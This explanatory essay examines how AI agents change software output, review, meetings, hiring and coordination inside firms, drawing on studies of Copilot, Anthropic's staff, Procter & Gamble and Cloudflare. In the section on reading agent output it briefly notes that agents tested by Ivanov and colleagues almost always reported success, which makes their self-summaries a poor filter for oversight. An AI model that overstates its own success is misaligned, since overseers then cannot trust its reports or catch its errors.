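If review is the bottleneck, an agent that reviews code could raise output more than a faster one that writes it. Suppose half of the changes submitted for the address feature are good enough, and an AI reviewer accepts all the good ones and a fifth of the bad ones. People then read only the 60 of every 100 changes that it accepts, and their review time falls from 15 hours to 9. With coding five times as fast, the feature takes 70 hours in total and the gain in output rises from 32% to 43%. The shop would get the same gain from an agent that wrote code instantly but left review time unchanged.

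AI review is already common. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, Copilot has completed more than 60 million reviews, and an agent takes part in over a fifth of all reviews on the site. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's revised study have adopted AI review tools, but people at those firms still do most of the reviewing and write most of the comments. The firms still have a review queue, although it might have been longer without the tools.

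People have already stopped reviewing much of the code in some open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing also got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for code written by people alone.

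*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and this share hardly changed after agents arrived. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors predates agents.

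At He and colleagues' company, AI took over much of the review without a rise in reversed changes. This is encouraging, but none of the evidence here shows that AI reviewers catch the faults that matter. A reviewing agent may rely on the same outdated rule as the agent that wrote the code, just as an agent can repeat a mistake from its own code in the test it writes.

A project can also limit how much code its reviewers receive. The programmer Armin Ronacher gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from untrusted contributors. This saves reviewers' time but gives up some of the extra output.

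People also hold up agents before review begins. At Anthropic, 80% of delays in sessions with its Claude models come from agents waiting for human input, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A reviewing agent wouldn't help with a question like which customers should get a new feature first.

### Do demand and decisions set the limit?

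Even if agents took over all coding and review, the address feature would still need the other 55 hours, so the shop could work at most 82% faster. This other work can also fall behind. *AI native software development needs generalists* describes teams that built features so quickly that the marketing department struggled to explain them to users. It also gives the example of a product that takes a day to build and a week for the legal department to review.

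Chen and Stratton's projections include much larger gains. According to Woodruff, they project that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its current pace, but will rise 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. To more than quadruple its output, a firm would also have to be more than four times as fast at deciding what to build, getting it approved and finding people who want it. At the shop, agents would have to do much of the coordination as well.

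*Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier analysis by Chen and Stratton, found that engineers' work shifted slightly towards coding, rather than towards these decisions, after their firms adopted AI. It used descriptions of about 17 million tasks from 500 firms to separate tasks suited to AI, which rely on coding and need little knowledge of the company, from the rest. The suitable tasks, which were less likely to require collaboration or planning, rose from 54% to 55% of an engineer's work. The analysis covered interactive tools and not autonomous agents, which may change the mix more.

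The limit on output probably differs between kinds of software. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, changes wait longer for approval, which suggests that those firms still want more software than they can review. If they had run out of useful things to build, developers would have little reason to keep submitting code. New apps reach the app stores but find few users. A solo developer can release an app every week without waiting for a reviewer, but a faster coding agent won't make more people download it.

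## What AI tools have done to email, meetings and attention

Faster coding agents don't reduce the number of emails developers and managers have to answer or meetings they have to attend. In a large randomized trial, an AI assistant cut the time office workers spent on email but not in meetings. Anthropic's staff now direct many agents at once. They spend more time in meetings than they did a year ago, and the agents spend most of each session waiting for a person.

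### A trial with 7,137 office workers

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 7,137 workers. Half of them, chosen at random, received access to Copilot for six months. It could summarize a chain of emails, draft a reply or answer questions about a meeting, but unlike an agent, it left the next step to the worker.

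Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in each program, but not what they wrote. In the table, regular use means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Outcome | Average before the trial | Effect of being offered Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours a week | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Time in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 hours a week | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
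| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours a week | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours a week | No significant change | No significant change |
| Documents completed as main author | 0.8 a week | No significant change | No significant change |
| Time from starting to finishing a document with colleagues | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |
| Time from starting to finishing a document alone | 158 hours | No significant change | No significant change |

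The 3.6-hour saving is less certain than the 1.3-hour saving. Being offered Copilot cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours on average, and the figures imply that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. The 3.6 comes from dividing 1.3 by 0.36, which assumes that only regular users saved time. If occasional users also saved some, 3.6 hours overstates the saving for regular users.

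A 2026 revision of the paper counts users more broadly. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, 80% of workers with access used Copilot in the second half of the trial, and they saved about two hours a week, or 17% of their email time. Among everyone offered access, the saving was 1.4 hours, almost the same as in the first version. In a Microsoft survey cited in *Need or Reputation?* (2026), 64% of Copilot users said they spent less time on email because of it.

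People with Copilot spent less time on correspondence but replied to about as many conversations as before, and about as quickly. Dillon and colleagues couldn't see everything these workers did with the hours they saved. But the workers didn't spend significantly more time writing documents, and the revised paper reports no clear change in the number or kind of tasks they did.

Workers with Copilot finished shared documents sooner, by about three days out of twelve for regular users. This result is less expected, because shared documents need several people. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable using AI to keep track of colleagues' edits than to draft text. One author can track edits this way without asking the others to change how they work.

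### Why meetings stayed the same

Workers used Copilot more often in meetings than in email or documents, yet they spent no less time in meetings. Suppose eight people at the furniture shop attend an hour-long update every Monday, and only the head of customer service has an AI assistant that summarizes it. The head can leave early and read a summary of the rest, but the other seven still need the meeting. Replacing it with a written update would save eight hours a week, minus the time to write and read the update, but all eight would have to agree to the change.

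Dillon and colleagues prefer a similar explanation. Employees can reorganize their inboxes without permission, but shortening a meeting requires colleagues to agree on a new routine. The median worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. Joining late or leaving early, the one change to meetings that people could make alone, rose by only half a percentage point from a base of 31% among workers offered Copilot.

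Another possibility is that Copilot made meetings more useful, so people held more of them, canceling out the time saved. Dillon and colleagues looked for signs of this in the types of meetings people attended and found little change.

They also checked whether Copilot had a larger effect on workers with more colleagues who had it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence about what happens when a whole team has the tool, because even in the group with more access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

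An earlier report on the experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms and suggests that the results depend on the firm. Meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at an equal number, so the average change of zero hides some real changes in both directions. Use of the tool ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than that person's work patterns before the trial did.

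Today's assistants are much better than those of 2024 and might save more time on email. But even with better summaries, one employee still wouldn't have the power to cancel a meeting for everyone else.

### A company organized around agents

Anthropic has gone much further in changing shared routines. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 16, 2026) studies the company's own staff. It describes Anthropic as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy because the company has built its workflows around AI.

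Employees in their study chose when to start using agents, so it was not a trial. The study draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output measures for different jobs, staff surveys, calendars, patterns of communication in Slack and interviewers' notes on people the company hired. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, adds that the researchers interviewed 17 employees and that Anthropic released totals and charts but no raw data. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the analysis.

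Anthropic also has a financial interest in the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article reporting that the company could list on the stock market as early as November. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the newspaper that the report came from "a company that wants to sell shares" and that no outside auditor had assessed it. These are good reasons to be wary of the claim that other firms will come to work as Anthropic does now, but weaker reasons to doubt simple counts, such as hours in meetings, which would be risky to falsify before a stock listing.

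Agents at Anthropic do a good deal of office work as well as coding. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that non-technical employees use agents to watch their email and calendars, turn messages into to-do lists and brief them before meetings. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, 腾讯科技's Chinese account of Anthropic's internal study, describes an executive assistant who built an agent to sort email and manage a calendar. The assistant said the team had moved from basic administration to higher-level coordination and planning.

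The company also now expects people to do less work in unlogged meetings and direct messages, which agents can't access. Wilmers and colleagues describe such private work as "discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". The firms in the Copilot trial had mostly not made this change, because few employees had the tool.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. PyTorchKR gives the ratio in the research departments as 19 to 1. Agent hours cover only interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs, not agents that run on their own. They include the time agents spend using tools but exclude any wait longer than 30 minutes. Wilmers and colleagues calculated employee hours by multiplying the number of staff by 40 hours a week.

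The ratio compares hours, so it doesn't show that agents did six times as much work as people. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) points out that three agents working at the same time for one hour count as three hours. An afternoon that an agent spends on a bad idea adds as much to the total as an afternoon spent fixing a serious bug. Employees at a fast-growing AI company may also work more than the assumed 40 hours a week, which would make the ratio too high.

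Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025, and the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Part of the sales increase probably came from rising demand for Anthropic's products rather than from AI tools.

Wilmers and colleagues tracked 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who didn't, dating adoption from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The adopters went on to write much more code, and coworkers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code the same people had written by hand in the same part of the repository. But the researchers acknowledge that "tool adoption is not random", and that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or a better business.

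### Agents waiting for an answer

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

Suppose an agent at the furniture shop works for 12 minutes and then asks a question that takes its developer 3 minutes to answer. The developer can keep five agents busy, because four work while the fifth gets its answer. With 20 agents, answering everybody takes an hour, so each agent works for 12 minutes and waits for 48, or 80% of the time. The developer answers 20 questions an hour in either case, so the 15 extra agents don't increase the amount of work done.

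If an agent works for *a* minutes between questions and each answer takes *h* minutes, one person can keep

(a + h) / h

agents busy. Doubling the agents' speed reduces *a* from 12 minutes to 6, and the developer can then keep only three of them busy. The limit of 20 answers an hour stays the same. Output would rise only if the agents could do more between questions, or if the questions became quicker to answer.

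However, a relaxed developer who runs a single agent and checks on it once an hour could also leave it idle for 48 minutes of that hour, which is the same 80%. An idle agent is far cheaper than an idle employee, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Guardian that calling human attention a bottleneck was "such a strange way to put it". The waiting time is consistent with employees being overloaded but doesn't prove it.

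Agents also make it hard to decide which question to answer first. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who use the same tone to ask for help with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. If a developer has 20 questions waiting and answers them in random order, taking 3 minutes on each, an urgent one will wait almost half an hour on average. If urgent questions were reliably labeled, the developer could answer that one first without spending more time in total.

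A reliable label requires information about the person as well as the task. An agent may detect that it can't continue until somebody decides how gift labels should look, but it may have no information that the website is down and the developer is trying to fix it. Hochstein connects this to Gary Klein and colleagues' argument, made more than 20 years ago, that an automated team member needs a model of what the people around it believe and intend. Without one, it can't judge when an interruption is worthwhile.

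### Managing agents

Some employees use more agents to deal with the requests. One engineer has an agent that screens messages from the others, and another wrote a performance review of a group of agents to find out why they communicated badly. Anthropic calls this meta-work, the work of directing, monitoring and organizing AI agents. It also includes writing plans for groups of agents, building dashboards to track their progress and setting up one agent to review another's work.

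The share of interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%, according to Hochstein. Wilmers and colleagues estimated the share of meta-work by using an automatic classifier to sort 2,000 chats, based on one-line summaries, into those about the work itself and those about organizing agents. A one-line summary can easily leave this distinction unclear, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

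They are also percentages of sessions. Bot Mutiny's account gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but a session can last two minutes or most of a day, and many working hours involve no session at all. An April survey gives some independent support for the trend. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that when Anthropic asked staff an open question about how AI had changed their daily work, 20% of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing agents.

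Meta-work is coordination under Malone and Crowston's definition, because it involves managing dependencies between the work of different agents and people. Automating coding has therefore given engineers more coordination to do, of a new kind. This coordination should be easier to automate than a budget meeting, because coding agents don't compete for money or resent losing an argument. The screening agent is an early attempt to automate it.

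### More time in meetings

The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. For technical staff who don't manage anyone, the increase is 16%. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more conversation. They add that when engineers take a break from managing agents, it is usually to join a meeting.

Other changes at Anthropic could have caused much of this increase. The company tripled in size within a year, and growth leads to more meetings with or without AI. Existing staff have to interview candidates and train new colleagues, and a decision that used to involve three people may now involve eight.

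The company also hired heavily in sales, finance and recruiting, where people may attend more meetings. Token Runner reports that the technical share of the staff fell from 61% to 56%. That shift is too small to explain the whole rise. If non-technical employees spent twice as much time in meetings as technical ones, the shift would raise the company's average meeting time by less than 4%. This estimate is rough, because a median can move differently from an average and the mix of jobs within each group may also have changed.

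The figure for technical staff who manage nobody removes the effect of hiring more salespeople or managers, but not the effect of growth. These employees have also become more senior on average, and senior engineers probably attend more meetings. Anthropic's ratio of engineers to product managers has risen to 17 to 1, so engineers may be taking on discussions that product managers used to handle. The 16% figure is therefore good evidence that agents haven't freed Anthropic's engineers from meetings, but it doesn't show that agents caused the increase.

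Some informal coordination may have declined at the same time. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* summarizes the company's earlier research on its own staff, who reported asking Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. Some missed the contact, and one said junior people came to them with questions less often. Calendars don't record such conversations, so total time talking to colleagues could have risen by less than the meeting figures suggest.

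### 424 hours of reading a week

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They took the output of interactive sessions, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model produces, often shorter than a word), counted each token as 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words per minute:

reading hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60).

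One hour of reading therefore covers 20,000 tokens, or 15,000 words. Hochstein lists the results for four groups of departments. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the formula.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Words | Share a person could read in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 38% |
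| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 2% |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer couldn't read all of this even without sleeping. The estimate overstates how much needs reading, because agents write drafts they later replace, commands that matter only for a moment and the same file several times. It also understates how long careful reading takes, because 250 words per minute is a normal speed for easy prose, and checking a contract or difficult code takes much longer per word.

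People who oversee agents therefore have to choose what to look at. An engineer who read a random 2% of the output would have a 2% chance of seeing any particular harmful command. To do better, the engineer needs something to help select what to read, such as a failed test, a summary or a second agent that flags suspicious actions. The quality of the oversight then depends on the quality of that filter. A summary by the agent that did the work is a poor filter, given that the agents Ivanov and colleagues tested almost always reported success.

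An accountant with 43 hours of agent output to read may miss worse mistakes than an engineer with 424 hours, because tests check much of the code that engineers never read but don't check an agent's assumption about next year's sales.

### Fewer junior engineers

Anthropic has also changed whom it hires. Juniors fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff.

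These are percentages from a company that was growing quickly. If technical hiring tripled over the period, a fall from 27% to 9% would leave the number of junior hires unchanged. If the company tripled in size while the technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56%, the number of junior technical employees would still have grown by about 80%. This is a rough estimate because the periods behind the figures don't match exactly, but it shows that the number of junior jobs can grow even as their share falls.

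Evidence suggests that AI contributed to the change. In April, roughly one in three managers in machine learning, and one in five in software, reported that AI had reduced their hiring. Teams that used Claude heavily had begun to question their need for juniors in January, when they found they could delegate more coding and bug-finding. In non-technical departments, junior shares barely moved, and PyTorchKR puts juniors there at 26% of hires and 25% of staff. A general preference for experienced people would probably have lowered these shares too.

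The managers' explanations could be partly wrong, since a company that attracts more experienced applicants may choose them for other reasons. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University told the Guardian that job markets exposed to AI in the wider economy had already worsened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In its interviews at 58 other companies, Anthropic also heard of reduced hiring but few layoffs.

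Interviewers at Anthropic now give more weight to autonomy and judgment relative to technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan. An engineer who must choose which 2% of an agent's output to read needs that judgment. Hochstein worries that because people acquire it by first doing the well-defined tasks that agents have taken over, firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually run short of seniors. Baker called the shift "shortsighted".

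Anthropic has measures to protect its current employees, including stock ownership, an early warning system for jobs at risk and transfers to other teams. For example, a group that wrote short texts for the company's website moved to writing instructions and tests for Claude after AI took over that work. Staff with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, because they only protect people who already work there.

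## Whether firms can remove coordination instead of automating it

A firm can eliminate a meeting without automating it. If one person working with agents can do a job that used to take three, those three no longer need to meet. Coordination work could then be more exposed than coding, because firms might stop needing it before agents learned to do it well. An experiment at Procter & Gamble and interviews at 58 companies suggest that AI lets one person cover work that used to pass between several. There is less evidence that it reduces coordination across whole firms.

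### Fewer people, fewer links

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, gave the standard arithmetic in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone on a team of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2.

A team of ten has 45 links between pairs of members and a team of four has six, so cutting 60% of the people removes 87% of the links.

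Faster work makes the smaller team more attractive. Suppose a project takes 400 hours of work, which the team divides equally, and each pair of colleagues also has to talk for two hours. Each person then spends

400 / n + 2(n − 1)

hours on the project. If agents reduce the 400 hours to 100 but the conversations take as long as before, the results are:

| Team size | Links | Hours per person without agents | Hours per person with agents | Total working hours with agents |
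|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 58 | 28 | 280 |
| 7 | 21 | 69 | 26 | 184 |
| 4 | 6 | 106 | 31 | 124 |

Without agents, the team of ten finishes far sooner than the team of four. With agents, it finishes only three hours sooner, and the firm pays for more than twice as many hours. Talking takes up 64% of each person's time on the larger team, up from 31% without agents. A firm would have good reason to choose the smaller team, even though the agents take no part in conversations.

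This also weakens the earlier calculation for the furniture shop's address feature. That calculation assumed that the 55 hours of work other than coding and review would stay fixed, which limited the gain from faster coding to 32%. If a smaller team needed only 35 of those hours, the gain would be 79%.

### What the count leaves out

Few firms require everyone to talk to everyone. If one member of a ten-person team manages the other nine, the team can work with nine links, and a team of four can work with three. Shrinking the team also doesn't remove its links to outsiders. Suppose the team deals with 12 of them, such as the warehouse manager, the finance director, large customers and a regulator. If every pair of team members is linked, as in Brooks's count, shrinking the team from ten to four reduces the total from 57 links to 18, or by 68%. If members are linked only through a manager,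 the total falls from 21 to 15, or by 29%. Either way, each remaining person deals with three outsiders on average instead of about one.

Some outside rules also require a certain number of people. If a firm's bank requires two employees to approve every large payment, one employee with an agent won't meet that requirement.

Brooks thought a small team working alone would take too long to build a large system, so he favored Harlan Mills's proposal for teams in which one chief programmer designs and writes the program while others test, document and edit. A project with 200 people would then have to coordinate the ideas of only 20 chief programmers, reducing the number of pairs of people from 19,900 to 190. Agents could fill many of the supporting roles, but the chief programmer would have to direct them, and at Anthropic that kind of meta-work already takes up more than a fifth of interactive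 sessions.

### Replacing a teammate at Procter & Gamble

The arithmetic assumes that four people can do what ten did, including the parts that need different expertise. The best-known test of this assumption took place in 2024 at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, where 776 professionals spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) describe randomly assigning them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then graded the proposals.

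The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average proposal quality was above the average for people working alone without AI. The last column converts this into the share of those solo proposals that the group's average proposal would beat, assuming a normal distribution.

| Arrangement | Gain in quality | Share of solo proposals beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 59% |
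| One person with AI | 0.37 | 64% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 65% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. On average, adding a human teammate to a person who already had AI made almost no difference, although pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth. People working alone with AI spent about 16% less time on the task than those working alone without it.

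The experiment is also relevant to work that passes between departments. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial staff tended to propose marketing and sales ideas. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals, so the assistant supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from the other department would have had.

However, a colleague from another department contributes more than knowledge. A commercial specialist who helps write a proposal may later defend it to the sales department or find money for it. The experiment ended when the proposals were graded, so it shows that AI can replace much of what a teammate contributes to an idea, but it doesn't show that the idea would have won as much support inside the company.

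### Which hand-offs disappear

Firms divide work among specialists because specialists are better at their own steps, but every division creates a hand-off. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice, in which production is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or with AI's help, or AI can carry out several neighboring steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain.

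Suppose a job has eight steps, an agent can do four of them, and a person needs ten minutes to check the agent's work each time it is handed back. Checking takes ten minutes in total if the agent's four steps are consecutive, but 40 if they alternate with human steps, because the person has to check after each one. The model therefore implies that a firm may give an agent a step that a person does better, because interrupting the agent's sequence would add checking time that outweighs the person's advantage.

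The paper finds some support for this in data on jobs. AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighboring ones, and jobs use AI less when the steps AI can do well are scattered. This helps explain why improvements in AI could affect coordination suddenly. An agent that learns to do one awkward step in the middle of a process can connect the AI-run steps before and after it, which removes the hand-offs on both sides.

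### Interviews at 58 companies

Firms that use AI heavily have begun to redraw jobs in this way. For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, reports that some companies had combined the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, and that others let one salesperson find a customer, close the sale and look after the customer afterwards. Giving one person the work of four specialists on a product removes the six links between them. But if the firm gives each of the four a product of their own, they still have to coordinate wherever their products interact.

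At a construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning, ask about progress and compile a daily report for the client. An agent now does this, and the managers spend more time discussing important problems with clients. The company automated the sharing of context, which was already the part of coordination most open to agents, and used the time saved for another kind of coordination.

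A different company introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, writes that the company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Huxiu describes the 90% as a goal that depended on each reviewer handling twice as many documents. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade staff to accept the doubled workload and considered offering gift cards. The agent had reduced the work per document, but the saving still required managers and employees to agree on the workload.

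The 90% also refers to new jobs, not existing ones. If a firm with 100 reviewers planned to hire 20 more, a 90% cut means it hires two. It ends up with 102 reviewers instead of 120, or 15% fewer.

About two-thirds of the companies told Anthropic they were hiring less because of AI, while ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce the tools. Only two had dismissed people because automation eliminated their positions, though Huxiu adds that five had dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI. According to Neely, most of the reduced hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the usual staff, and about a third came from not replacing people who left. Nine companies had cut outside contractors, including a financial firm that dropped more than 100 overseas.

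AI also created new coordination problems at some of these companies. Heavy users sent colleagues long AI-written messages that took far longer to understand than to produce, including seven pages of instructions for an IT team. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it lacked the staff to support customers in all of them.

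The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that all the companies were American customers of Anthropic, and that the researchers chose them for variety and not to represent the economy. The sample leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave up. Anonymity may have made interviewees more candid about layoffs, but they were estimating what their firms would have done without AI. A manager may credit AI for a hiring freeze that weak sales would have caused anyway.

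It is also uncertain whether reorganizing work leads to large gains from AI. The uses that interviewees estimated to be most valuable often came with changes to jobs and workflows, but companies may have reorganized only around tools that had already proved useful.

### Builders, sellers and measurers

Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, is a more direct example of a firm cutting the people who keep track of others' work. On May 7, 2026, it announced that it would lay off 1,100 employees, about a fifth of its staff. Ellison (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Cut 1,100 Jobs* that the company had just announced record quarterly revenue of $639.8 million, up 34% in a year.

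In an email to staff explaining the decision, the founders wrote that employees' use of AI had risen 600% in three months and that people in engineering, personnel, finance and marketing ran thousands of agent sessions a day, according to NeuronFeed. They said the cuts did not reflect anyone's performance and were part of rethinking "every internal process, team, and role across the company." The Stack reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive, added on X that AI had streamlined many back-office roles and that the layoffs affected very few engineers or customer-facing salespeople.

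Two weeks later, Prince divided employees into builders, sellers and measurers in an article for the Wall Street Journal. According to The Decoder's summary, he argues that if AI makes an engineer ten times as productive, a company should hire as many engineers as it can. He thinks salespeople are safe because people still control budgets and prefer to buy from people they trust. But he says AI can now measure what happens inside an organization in more detail than the best employees could, so measurers will lose their jobs.

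This reverses the usual forecast that programmers will lose their jobs first. It also splits coordination into measuring, which covers much of the work of gathering and reporting information so that others can decide, and selling, which depends on winning someone's agreement. Prince expects AI to take over only the measuring. That fits the evidence that agents are better at sharing context than at getting consent, although his argument about salespeople would apply equally to an employee who has to persuade the finance director.

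None of these statements shows that agents had taken over the work of the 1,100 people. The 600% figure measures use, not results, and a company that starts from a low level can reach it quickly. It also covers engineers, who mostly kept their jobs, so heavy use of AI can't by itself explain who was dismissed. Better evidence would list the tasks these employees did before May and show who or what did them in the autumn, and how many errors were made. Some tasks may have passed to colleagues, and the company may have stopped doing others.

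Cloudflare also sells tools for building AI agents, so it has a reason to present itself as a successful user. The investor Marc Andreessen has a less flattering explanation for such cuts in general. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that essentially every large company is overstaffed, many by 75%, and that AI now gives them an excuse to cut jobs. He gave no evidence for the 75%. Both explanations could be true, since better measurement could help a company discover jobs it never needed.

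The layoffs cost about $150 million, or roughly $136,000 for each person dismissed, according to The Stack. Spending that much suggests that the company expected lasting savings. But Prince expected total staff to keep growing, and the company had a record number of open positions. The Next Web's *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (2026) cites LinkedIn data, collected by the bank BNP Paribas, showing that the number of engineers rose from 1,308 to 1,894 within weeks. Some of this 45% increase may reflect summer interns or people changing their job titles. If even some of it is real, Cloudflare changed the mix of its staff more than it shrank, and the new engineers will also need to coordinate.

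### Will firms with fewer vetoes win?

Large firms may find it hard to remove coordination because the people whose jobs would disappear can often block the change. Empiricrafting therefore expects new firms in which few people can veto changes to take over many markets. Anthropic's report on its own staff, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), describes a hypothetical extreme in which founders of one-person startups direct "swarms of agents" and earn billions.

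Fewer vetoes could make decisions much faster. In the phone-line example, six people with a veto would all agree 53% of the time, while two would agree 81% of the time. But vetoes also stop bad proposals. If each person has a 30% chance of noticing a serious fault, at least one of six people will catch it 88% of the time, compared with 51% for two people. Removing vetoes therefore helps most where mistakes are easy to reverse, as in a small app, and least where they are hard to reverse, as in banking or medicine.

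Some new firms already operate with very few people. Six startups interviewed by Anthropic estimated that without AI they would need four times as many employees on average, and Huxiu reports that the operations chief of one company spends 90% of the operating budget on AI use and 10% on people. These are guesses by enthusiasts about firms that might never have existed without AI. They indicate how many people a startup needs, but not whether it takes customers from larger rivals.

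A small firm also buys much of what a large one does for itself. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist partly because finding suppliers and negotiating contracts takes time and money. A three-person furniture shop that rents its warehouse and hires an outside call center avoids internal disputes over weekend staffing, but it has to negotiate the price of weekend calls with the call center. AI agents could favor small firms by making such contracts less expensive to arrange, though they could also favor large firms by lowering the cost of management.

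Large firms have an advantage wherever AI needs a lot of preparation. If the shop spends 200 hours connecting an agent to its order records, and the agent saves six minutes per order, the shop recovers those hours after 2,000 orders. A large retailer might process that many in a day, while a tiny one might take years. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues include fixed costs of this kind in a model of computer vision, used for tasks such as inspecting goods by camera. They project that automation will reach 23% of American firms by 2035, and that these firms will account for 60% of employment. The average firm that automates would have about five times as many employees as the average firm that doesn't. General-purpose agents need less special training than the vision systems in the model, so the advantage of size may be smaller for office work,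 but someone still has to write down the firm's rules and organize its records.

A founder with many agents also has to divide the work and combine the results. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a project must be done one step at a time, 50 agents can finish it at most 8.5 times as fast as one agent. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI discusses this kind of limit for AI research in *Will parallelization limits delay an intelligence explosion?* (July 2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement.

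The limit is more severe for some kinds of work than others. Dozens of agents could prove Fermat's Last Theorem together because each intermediate theorem had an exact statement. In a business, the steps that can't run in parallel often include the founder's own decisions. A large firm has many managers who can decide different questions at the same time, but a lone founder has to decide them one by one.

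A successful small firm may not stay small, either. Every, which publishes writing about AI and builds software, is an example. Its *After Automation* (2026) describes a team of almost 30 people that uses agents for coding, writing, design and customer service, and has automated everything it can. The company reports more human work than ever and still employs people to answer customers. In *Transcript*, an interview about the essay, Shipper describes tripling the company's headcount. By Brooks's count, growing from ten people to 30 raises the number of links between them from 45 to 435.

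## Exposure scores, hiring and employment

If AI lets firms do the same work with fewer people, jobs should become scarcer first in the occupations whose tasks AI does best. To test this, economists give each occupation an exposure score and compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. By mid-2026 they had found no extra unemployment among the most exposed workers in the United States. They had found weaker employment among exposed workers in their early twenties, but they disagree about how much of it AI caused.

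### How to score an occupation

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score that many studies use. It covers 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise.

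An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores:

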